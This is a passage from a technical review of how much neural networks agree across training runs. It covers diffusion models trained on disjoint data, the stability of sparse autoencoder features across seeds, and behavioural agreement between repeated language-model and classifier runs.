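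They describe their result as model variance falling to zero, but they don't say whether the two networks in a pair had the same starting weights. If they did, the experiment would omit part of the seed variance. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) later trained a UNet and a diffusion transformer on each of two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks generated similar images from the same noise. A UNet and a transformer can't have the same starting weights, so the agreement between them doesn't depend on a shared start.

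### Agreement on the same data

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2026, first released in 2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared different diffusion models trained on the same data. For each pair of models, they generated images from the same 10,000 initial noises and counted how often the two images scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copies. Among seven models trained on CIFAR-10, which differed in architecture, training method and sampling method, even the least similar pair exceeded this threshold for 70% of the noises.

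Since all seven used the same data, the result says nothing directly about data variance. But Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the shared training set, and their results complement those from disjoint sets:

| Training set | Models trained on the same images | Models trained on disjoint images |
|---|---|---|
| Small | agree, because they reproduce the same training images | disagree, because each reproduces its own |
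| Intermediate | agree less | agree only partly |
| Large | agree on new images | agree on new images |

Nearly all the variance comes from the data when the sets are small. The choice of model also matters at intermediate sizes, and neither matters much when the sets are large. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and Zhang and colleagues changed the architecture as well as the seed.

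In another test, Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with one trained model and trained a second model only on those images. Given the same noise, the two models produced images that passed the similarity test for 80% of the noises. The second model was not trained on any of the original photographs, so it must have learned the first model's mapping from noises to images using the generated images alone.

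They found little of this agreement in two other kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), and took its absence as a sign that these models fail to capture the distribution of the data. That doesn't follow, because two GANs could generate exactly the same distribution and still produce different images from the same latent vector, the list of random numbers that a GAN or VAE turns directly into an image. Wang and colleagues point out that a random latent vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating every vector before it enters the generator therefore changes which vector gives which image, but not how often each image appears. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the distribution fixes the score at each noise level, and with a deterministic sampler the score also fixes which noise leads to which image.

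### How much the average and covariance explain

Wang and colleagues tested whether simple statistics of the images could account for the agreement. The best linear denoiser uses only the average image μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together:

D(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

Here, I is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the images have variance λ, this denoiser keeps a fraction λ / (λ + σ²) of the difference from the average. If σ² is 1, it keeps 80% where λ is 4, but only 9% where λ is 0.1, since most of the difference there is probably noise.

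Two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same average and covariance, so their linear denoisers generate almost the same images, which also looked like those from the deep networks. To test whether the shared statistics matter, Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two subsets had different averages or variances along one direction. Networks trained on these subsets generated images that were much less alike.

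Shared statistics are only part of the explanation. Images closer to the linear prediction tended to be more consistent between the two subsets, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in consistency.

For linear denoisers, Wang and colleagues also worked out where disagreement should be greatest. With limited data, the average denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were not σ² but a larger number, κ. It therefore removes too much fine detail and pulls images towards the average face. The variance between training samples along a direction is proportional to

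λ / (λ + κ)²

For κ = 1, this is 0.083 at λ = 0.1, 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.083 at λ = 10. Every denoiser removes nearly everything where the images vary much less than the noise, and keeps nearly everything where they vary much more. They disagree most in between, where the right amount to keep depends strongly on the estimated variance.

The theory only partly carried over to deep networks. For UNets trained on 30,000 faces, Wang and colleagues predicted which of 1,000 initial noises would lead to the greatest disagreement, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual disagreement. The networks also differed much more than the linear theory predicted. As the training sets grew, the networks agreed more, mainly on the broad patterns that account for most of the variance between faces, while agreement on finer patterns stayed the same or declined.

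### Longer training and less noise

Models can agree early in training even with far fewer than 100,000 images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two diffusion models on disjoint sets of 2,048 faces and compared their outputs throughout training. At first, the models generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Later they diverged, and each began to reproduce its own training images.

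In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, Favero and colleagues found that the training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images. After 262,144 training steps, the rate of copying ranged from 100% for the smaller sets to 1% for 16,384 images. Disagreement between networks trained on small sets therefore depends on training time as well as the amount of data. Networks also agree more easily early in training, when they have learned only the broad structure of faces and there are fewer details on which they can differ.

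Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, also found that the agreement weakens in fine detail. They first reproduced the main result of Kadkhodaie and colleagues with disjoint sets of 100,000 faces, and found similar results for two other training objectives. They then added a small amount of noise to real photographs, instead of starting from pure noise, and compared the directions in which the two UNets changed the noisy images. The cosine similarity between the directions was high at σ = 1 but only 0.55 at σ = 0.001.

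That is still far above chance, since two random directions in an image of 6,400 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The changes are also tiny, so the resulting images look alike. But the bound on the density error weights low noise heavily, so similar-looking images are weak evidence that two networks have learned the same density in detail. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' sampler stops at σ = 0.05, so their generated images could not reveal differences at lower noise levels.

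The networks may disagree partly because they were poorly trained at these noise levels. Pavlova and Wei found that when the added noise was below about 0.05, the denoiser moved the image further from the clean original. There is little reason to expect two networks that perform badly to make the same errors.

### The same function without the same units

Two denoisers that compute nearly the same function are similar in a way that doesn't depend on their units. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a denoiser's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel, to calculate which patterns in a noisy image the denoiser keeps and which it removes. For faces, it keeps wave-like patterns that follow the contours of the face and fill its smooth areas. Two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same Jacobian and so keep the same patterns,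 even if none of their units match.

But nearly equal functions can have different derivatives. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example when they used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, which also uses the denoiser's derivatives. Agreement between UNets and transformers dropped markedly, though it remained strong within each type. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differing derivatives or unfamiliar inputs may be the cause.

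The Jacobian also doesn't show how the hidden layers compute these patterns, since networks with the same function can have different hidden activations. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* proves that, in a two-layer denoiser, memorising goes with activations concentrated in a few units, and generalising with more balanced ones. But many different sets of units can be balanced. Researchers would have to compare two denoisers' layers directly, by matching units or using a similarity measure, to establish that they share hidden features.

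Agreement between networks also doesn't show that the function they share is correct. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on images of discs that varied in only five ways, such as position and size. An ideal denoiser would keep five patterns at low noise, but the network also kept wave-like patterns that it should have removed. Two networks with this tendency could make the same error. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face image in the same random way, denoising became much worse, although an ideal denoiser would have done equally well. The architecture therefore helps determine what the networks agree on.

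### Classifiers and single training examples

Training constrains a classifier less than a denoiser. Adding noise gives a denoiser training inputs throughout the region around each image, and the target for every input is a full image. A classifier usually gets one label per image and little information about inputs between or beside the images. We therefore expect classifiers to agree less than denoisers, at least away from ordinary images. The 2013 MNIST experiment is consistent with this, since amplified adversarial examples transferred much less well between networks trained on different halves of the data than between networks trained on the same half.

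Classifiers trained on ordinary images have more in common. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) found in *Let's Agree to Agree* that networks learn to classify examples in a similar order. The order was most similar among networks of the same architecture, but networks of different architectures also learned the same examples first, and the stronger ones then learned more. The researchers also constructed artificial data sets on which the shared order disappeared, so it depends on the data as well as on how networks learn. A shared order is evidence about which examples are easy, but it doesn't show that networks learn the same features, because two networks could recognise an easy image by different patterns.

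Other predictions depend on whether one particular example was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this dependence for a training example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i, if i is in the training set) − P(correct on i, if it is not)

If networks classify an unusual photograph of a cat correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorization value is the difference, 0.75. For a typical photograph of a cat, the value would be close to zero. Feldman and Zhang estimated these values by training many networks on random subsets of the data and comparing those that had seen an example with those that had not. Averaging over many networks keeps the effect of the random seed from being mistaken for the effect of the example.

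An example can belong to only one of two disjoint subsets, so networks trained on them should disagree most often on examples with high memorization values. They can also disagree on test images, because Feldman and Zhang found that classifying some test images correctly depended on a single training image, usually one that looked similar. This helps explain how two classifiers can have the same accuracy and learn common examples in much the same order, yet differ on rare ones.

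### Text models

There is much less evidence on disjoint data for language models. Comparisons of Pythia models with different seeds used the same training text, so they measure only the variance due to the seed. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model for text, which fills in masked characters, on between 64 and 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. As with images, the model improved on new text before it began to copy its training passages, and copying began later with more data. But the experiment did not measure agreement between models trained on different passages.

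Most language models also lack the shared starting noise that makes diffusion models easy to compare. They generate text one token at a time, usually by random sampling, so one different token early on can change the rest of the text. A better comparison would give two models the same passages and compare their probabilities for the next token. If models were trained with several seeds on each of several disjoint collections of text, the law of total variance could then separate the effect of the training text from that of the seed.

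## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it after the original network has finished training and treat the dictionary's entries, called latents, as candidates for the network's features. In this section, a feature is a direction in a layer that an SAE found.

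Most studies of how randomness affects SAEs train several SAEs on one fixed network and vary only the SAE's seed. They therefore test whether the extraction method gives repeatable results, not whether a second training run of the network would learn the same features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be the list of a layer's activations for one input. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

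ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns h into a longer list z, with one non-negative number for each latent. The decoder, W_dec, then rebuilds the activations. Each of its columns is the direction of one latent, usually with a length of 1, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. In the standard design, σ is ReLU, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, while the sum, known as the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero. A TopK SAE sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero instead of using an L1 penalty.

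Suppose a layer of two units has activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), at a penalty of 7α, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), at a penalty of 5α. Because the penalty is lower with the single latent, training tends to learn a latent for that direction if many inputs give activations along it.

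A dictionary can have many more latents than the layer has units, so an SAE may be able to separate features that the network stores in superposition, spread over shared units. Many latents each respond to one recognisable thing. According to Paulo and Belrose, some researchers hope that SAEs will eventually list all of a model's features, which might let them check, for example, that the model will never lie. This hope depends on two assumptions, that there is one correct decomposition of the activations and that SAEs find it. If both are true, two SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same latents.

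### Comparing two dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same layer have directions in the same space, so researchers can compare the directions without running any inputs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, and the usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in a layer with 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

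Paulo and Belrose trained their first two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

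Seven more SAEs were then trained on the Pythia layer, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, independent of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others.

A latent without a match can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted when the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well. One unmatched latent, which scored 0.865 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments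 of longer words. A researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Overlap was higher for standard ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The SAEs read the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. All of them received the same data in the same order. For each latent i in one SAE, the reappearance rate is

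pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent at a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. A latent counted as stable if its rate was at least 0.95, meaning it reappeared in 91 or more of the 95 other SAEs. It counted as unstable if its rate was at most 0.05, meaning it reappeared in no more than four. Of all latents, 52.2% were stable and 9.8% were unstable.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions but only 11.3% of those of stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0% of those of stable ones.

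To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Deleting even many unstable latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and GPT-2's predictions were only modestly worse when the reduced reconstruction was fed back into it. Deleting far fewer stable latents did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rare latent could still matter a great deal in the few passages where it is active.

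### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent may be missing from a second SAE because that SAE found nothing in the same part of the space, or because it divided that part differently. Suppose activations spread evenly in all directions over a plane. One SAE could cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could use latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Positive combinations of the latents in either set can produce any point in the plane. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match.

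Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one SAE occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59–65% of the layer's total compared with 80–81%. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also described another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Some of this agreement is expected, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of random directions. In a more specific test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE did almost equally well on another, so the unstable latents of different runs must lie in similar regions.

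Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each example was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 features almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to make latents unstable. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

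As a control, SAEs were also trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, so a high-scoring description is not enough to show that a latent reflects something the network learned. Stability distinguished the trained network from the random one much better than these scores did.

### Why the percentages differ so much

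An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that we would expect two of the GPT-2 SAEs to share 75% of their latents. This can be compared with the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different models, layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

Dictionary size has a large effect on how many features SAEs share across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 91.8% of their directions with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, and the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, so dictionary size may not account for the whole decline.

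Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the sentences in a language model's written reasoning into types. They trained it with five seeds, and an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched across seeds.

A small dictionary does not guarantee agreement, though. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied networks that learn to solve differential equations, taking a position and a time as input and outputting the solution at that point. The SAEs had just 512 latents and used ReLU with the L1 penalty, the design that was most repeatable in language models. Only 1–2% of latents matched at 0.7, and the average cosine between matched latents was about 0.35. This is close to chance, since the best cosine between a direction and 512 random ones in this 128-dimensional layer would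 be about 0.27.

| Study | Network | Latents | Shared by two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | reasoning model, sentence averages | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Patil and colleagues | equation solvers | 512 | 1–2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
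| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | about 131,000 | 30% |

The equation solvers may be an exception because their SAEs were hardly sparse. On a typical input, 77 to 141 of the 512 latents (15–28%) were active, compared with 0.4% in the GPT-2 study. With so many latents active, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the activations equally well. The inputs also vary in only two ways, position and time, so the activations may form a smooth surface with no natural division into separate features.

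The matching rule explains less of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues accepted the nearest latent as a match even if it was already matched to another latent, but one-to-one matching gave them nearly the same set of matches. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also requires the encoder directions to agree. This probably lowers their figures, though they found that the two cosines usually rise and fall together.

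Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents had only 0.3% of its latents unstable, but it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, while a TopK SAE with 64 active latents explained 89.2%. But JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent learns its own threshold for becoming active, were more stable than a TopK SAE that explained the same share of the variance (90.2%), with 3.8% of latents unstable compared with 11.8%. All of these SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same network, so the differences must come from how the SAEs were designed and trained.

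As Gerasimov and colleagues extended the SAE's training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### One useful decomposition or a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are best seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. The SAE's loss has many local minima, and different seeds lead to different ones. In their view, researchers can divide the space in several useful ways and then subdivide each part.

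Peng and colleagues argue that there is a fixed set of basic features, which they call atomic, and that SAEs find the most common ones first. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few atomic features and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these conditions, they prove that a good dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in which the feature occurs, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary is guaranteed to contain more of the common features.

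The theory predicts that latents in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. In the Gemini model, 72.6% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. In the wider dictionaries, latents that were active more often were more likely to persist.

It also predicts agreement between SAEs trained on different texts. Peng and colleagues kept the embedding models fixed and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections, some of which had no data set in common. Any two SAEs on the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. They compared this with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Usually about 1% of these directions matched, and never more than 15%, so the overall spread of the activations, which the principal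 components also describe, doesn't fully explain the SAEs' agreement.

As the dictionary grew, the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856, as it would if a stable core of features grew with the dictionary. But the number of unmatched latents rose faster, from 42 to 532 and then 14,912, so the share of matched latents fell. Most of the latents in a large dictionary could therefore still depend on the seed.

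Some of the variation may come from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. Suppose a network has one feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats, but the SAE has only two latents for them. It does best with one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent responds to all pets. With three latents, it can represent each feature separately. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all of them. In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. In the largest dictionary, a single latent again responded to more than 90% of the words in each of these groups. The gap at intermediate sizes disappeared when the researchers allowed more latents to be active, which suggests that the limit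 on active latents caused it.

The evidence favours a stable core of common features, but these aren't necessarily the features the network uses. Principal component analysis also gives the same directions every time on the same data, apart from their signs, and this doesn't make them the network's features. The core also has no sharp boundary. In GPT-2, about 38% of latents fell between the 0.05 limit for unstable latents and the 0.95 limit for stable ones, meaning that another SAE would sometimes find the same latent.

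### Attempts to make the latents repeatable

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute part of the instability to the freedom of the encoder. In an ordinary SAE, the direction that a latent reads from the activations can differ from the direction that it adds back. They found many latents for which the inner product of the two was close to zero, and these latents were less likely to reappear in another SAE. Their method forces the inner product to equal 1. If d is a latent's decoder direction and a is a freely trained list of weights, the encoder direction is

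w = a + [(1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²] d

For d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), this gives w = (1, 0.5), so w · d = 1. An activation of 5d then gives the latent a value of 5, before any bias, so the decoder can rebuild the activation exactly.

In a Gemma 2 language model, aligned SAEs with different seeds resembled each other more than ordinary SAEs did throughout training. The method also nearly eliminated dead latents, which never become active. That may explain part of the gain, because the stability score averages over all latents, and dead latents are unlikely to point in the same direction in two runs. The SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens. In GPT-2, instability was still falling at that stage, so the method may partly speed up an improvement that longer training would bring anyway.

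Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead tie the dictionary entries to typical points in the data. Brzozowski and Chung dispute the evidence that this makes the dictionaries stable. They say the runs agreed because they had all started from the same k-means clusters. Dictionaries that start out identical may remain similar even if the method does nothing to bring different starting points together. Brzozowski and Chung base this claim on their own companion paper and are proposing a competing method, so an independent test would be valuable, and it would have to start each run from different clusters.

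A shared seed can also produce misleading results when nobody intended it as a remedy. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers with this collection depended on that seed.

Another approach is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and briefly trained a new dictionary made from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, while a dictionary of the least repeatable latents did much worse. The new dictionary's high stability is expected, because its latents were selected for stability. The experiment shows that stable latents are sufficient for good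 reconstruction, but not how to get them from a single run. Some latents also became less stable during the final training, perhaps because less repeatable directions help with reconstruction.

Training the SAE to preserve the network's predictions does not solve the problem either. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, because they were concerned that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the data than about the network. They replaced the network's activations with the SAE's output and trained the SAE to keep the predictions the same. These SAEs needed fewer latents, but when the only other goal was sparsity, the latents were not robust across seeds and the activations in later layers differed more from the original ones. Stitching has a similar weakness when the connecting layer is trained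 only on the labels.

### SAEs on separately trained networks

Directions from two different networks lie in different spaces, so the cosine similarity between them has no meaning. Researchers can instead correlate the activations of autoencoder latents on the same inputs, as they do with single units. In the small artificial models of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, comparing latents this way revealed agreement between networks that did not show up when single units were matched.

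Peng and colleagues compared SAEs on two large embedding models from different families, the Gemini embedding model and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Each SAE had 131,072 latents. Over 89 million texts, about 11,000 pairs of latents had a correlation of at least 0.7, which is roughly 8% of each SAE's latents. At a threshold of 0.5, there were about 27,000 pairs, or 21%. Some of the shared latents were very specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch.

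These percentages probably underestimate what the two models share. To save computation, the search examined only the most promising pairs. The Gemini model read up to 10,000 characters of each text, while Nemotron read only 256 tokens. Even two SAEs on the Gemini model shared only 54.5% of their directions at a quarter of this width, so part of the mismatch between the models must come from the SAEs. To estimate how much, the researchers would need to correlate the latents of two SAEs with different seeds on the same model, at the same width.

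A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two networks together, which avoids the matching step. Each latent has a direction in both networks, and if that direction is very weak in one, that network may lack the feature. Venhoff and colleagues mention the use of crosscoders to compare chat models with their base models and find features specific to the chat models. But a chat model starts from the base model's trained weights, so this comparison can't show whether two independent runs would learn the same features.

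Venhoff and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with their base models. They used small SAEs to identify types of reasoning step in the reasoning models, then looked for directions that would produce the same steps in the base models. Adding these directions at points chosen with the help of the reasoning model closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning (from rewards for its answers), and about 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. It seems that further training can keep many of a network's existing features in use or replace them, depending on the method.

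For each of six differential equations, Patil and colleagues trained three networks with different seeds, and three SAEs with different seeds on each network. They subtracted one latent's contribution from the network's activations and measured the share of positions and times that contained 80% of the resulting change in the output. A small share means the latent's effect is localised. They report that this share was stable across network seeds for four of the six equations, with a standard deviation below 0.05, even though the SAEs had found different latents.

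If correct, this would mean a property of the latents can be stable even when the latents are not. But the published spreads for the six equations range from 0.11 to 0.33, so the claim of stability needs clearer support. Variation between the physical quantities studied may have made those figures larger. Two networks can also have latents that affect equally small areas in different places, so similar areas don't show that the networks share a feature. The researchers could have correlated latents across networks, because all the networks for an equation received the same grid of positions and times, but they compared dictionaries only within each network.

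## Repeated training runs compared by their behaviour

Researchers can also compare training runs by the networks' answers to the same inputs, without looking at activations. In this section, a feature is a property of the input that a network's answers depend on, such as word order.

### Accuracy and agreement

Two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs can agree on from 80 to 100 of them. If they make the same ten errors and choose the same wrong labels, they agree on all 100. If they never make an error on the same input, they disagree on 20. If there are only two labels and the errors are independent, both classifiers are right on about 81 inputs and both are wrong on about one, so they agree on about 82.

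Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers agree, and p_e is the share we would expect if each output its labels at its usual rates regardless of the input. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both classifiers output "yes" half the time, p_e is 0.5, and agreement on 82% of inputs gives a kappa of 0.64. If both output "yes" 5% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of inputs by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16.

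### Ten seeds at five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia language models from nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to measure how much the seed matters. With the original models, this made ten seeds per size. Each run used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens and lasted 143,000 steps.

The seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the training batches. The training program shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the batches.

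Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. Answers to individual questions varied much more. Kappa between each run and seed 0 of the same size peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Similar accuracy alone would produce much less agreement. Two models that each got a random half of the questions right, and chose evenly among the wrong options on the rest, would have a kappa of about 0.11.

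Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers. Accuracy had only begun to improve at that point, so the peak probably isn't a sign of shared knowledge. Each run's agreement with its own final answers was also low at first and mostly rose during training, but the runs didn't all settle on the same answers.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about a text from a model's activations. The probes covered seven tasks, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. At every model size, the scores followed a similar course across seeds, starting to improve around step 1,000 and reaching most of their final value by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations are similar across seeds. But they trained a separate probe for each model, so the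 scores show only that the same kinds of information are available in each one, and the models may represent that information in different directions. They also measured how fast each model changed, using the angle between the subspaces that the probes used at successive checkpoints (saved copies) of the same run, but they did not compare these subspaces across seeds.

To compare the phases of training, the researchers recorded statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their overall size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, the states followed one another in a fixed order, usually at similar times for models of the same size. For example, the 160-million-parameter models entered the last state around step 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1,600 steps. The 410-million-parameter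 models were less regular, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps for their first change of state, even without the two exceptional runs.

Those two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, had sudden spikes in training loss and large drops in accuracy. They entered the third state early, skipped the fourth and later returned to earlier states. The weight statistics departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. A regression on how long each of the ten largest models spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in their final accuracy, but with so few runs, the two outliers could account for most of that fit. The prediction was reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it would be little use for stopping a bad run early.

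### Variation that is mostly noise

A difference in test accuracy between two seeds doesn't necessarily mean that one network is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Test accuracy differed by 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and its standard deviation was 0.15 points.

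Jordan split the test images in half to find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better networks. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that the networks' errors on different images were almost independent across runs. For instance, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Under full independence, the variance of the test error between runs is

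Var = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of networks that misclassify image i. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. The estimate for ImageNet was almost the same.

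This applies to fully trained networks. After only four passes through the data, the estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points, so some networks really were better than others. But longer training doesn't remove the remaining test-set variation. Summers and Dinneen found a similar spread in performance after 50 passes and after 2,000.

Networks with stable accuracy can still disagree on individual images. If 36.2% of the networks classify an image correctly, many pairs must disagree about it. Jordan cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that two separately trained networks disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy would therefore agree on about 90% of inputs, halfway between the minimum possible agreement of 80% and the maximum of 100%.

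Jiang and colleagues also found that the share of networks predicting a label tends to match how often that label is correct. Among images that 30–40% of networks call "cat", for example, about 30–40% are cats. Jordan proved that if this holds for a task with two classes, and the networks barely differ in true accuracy, the variance of the test error between runs is roughly the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images. An average error rate of 10% on 10,000 images would give a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points, even if every network had the same true accuracy.

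### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks that perform almost identically on a standard test can behave very differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

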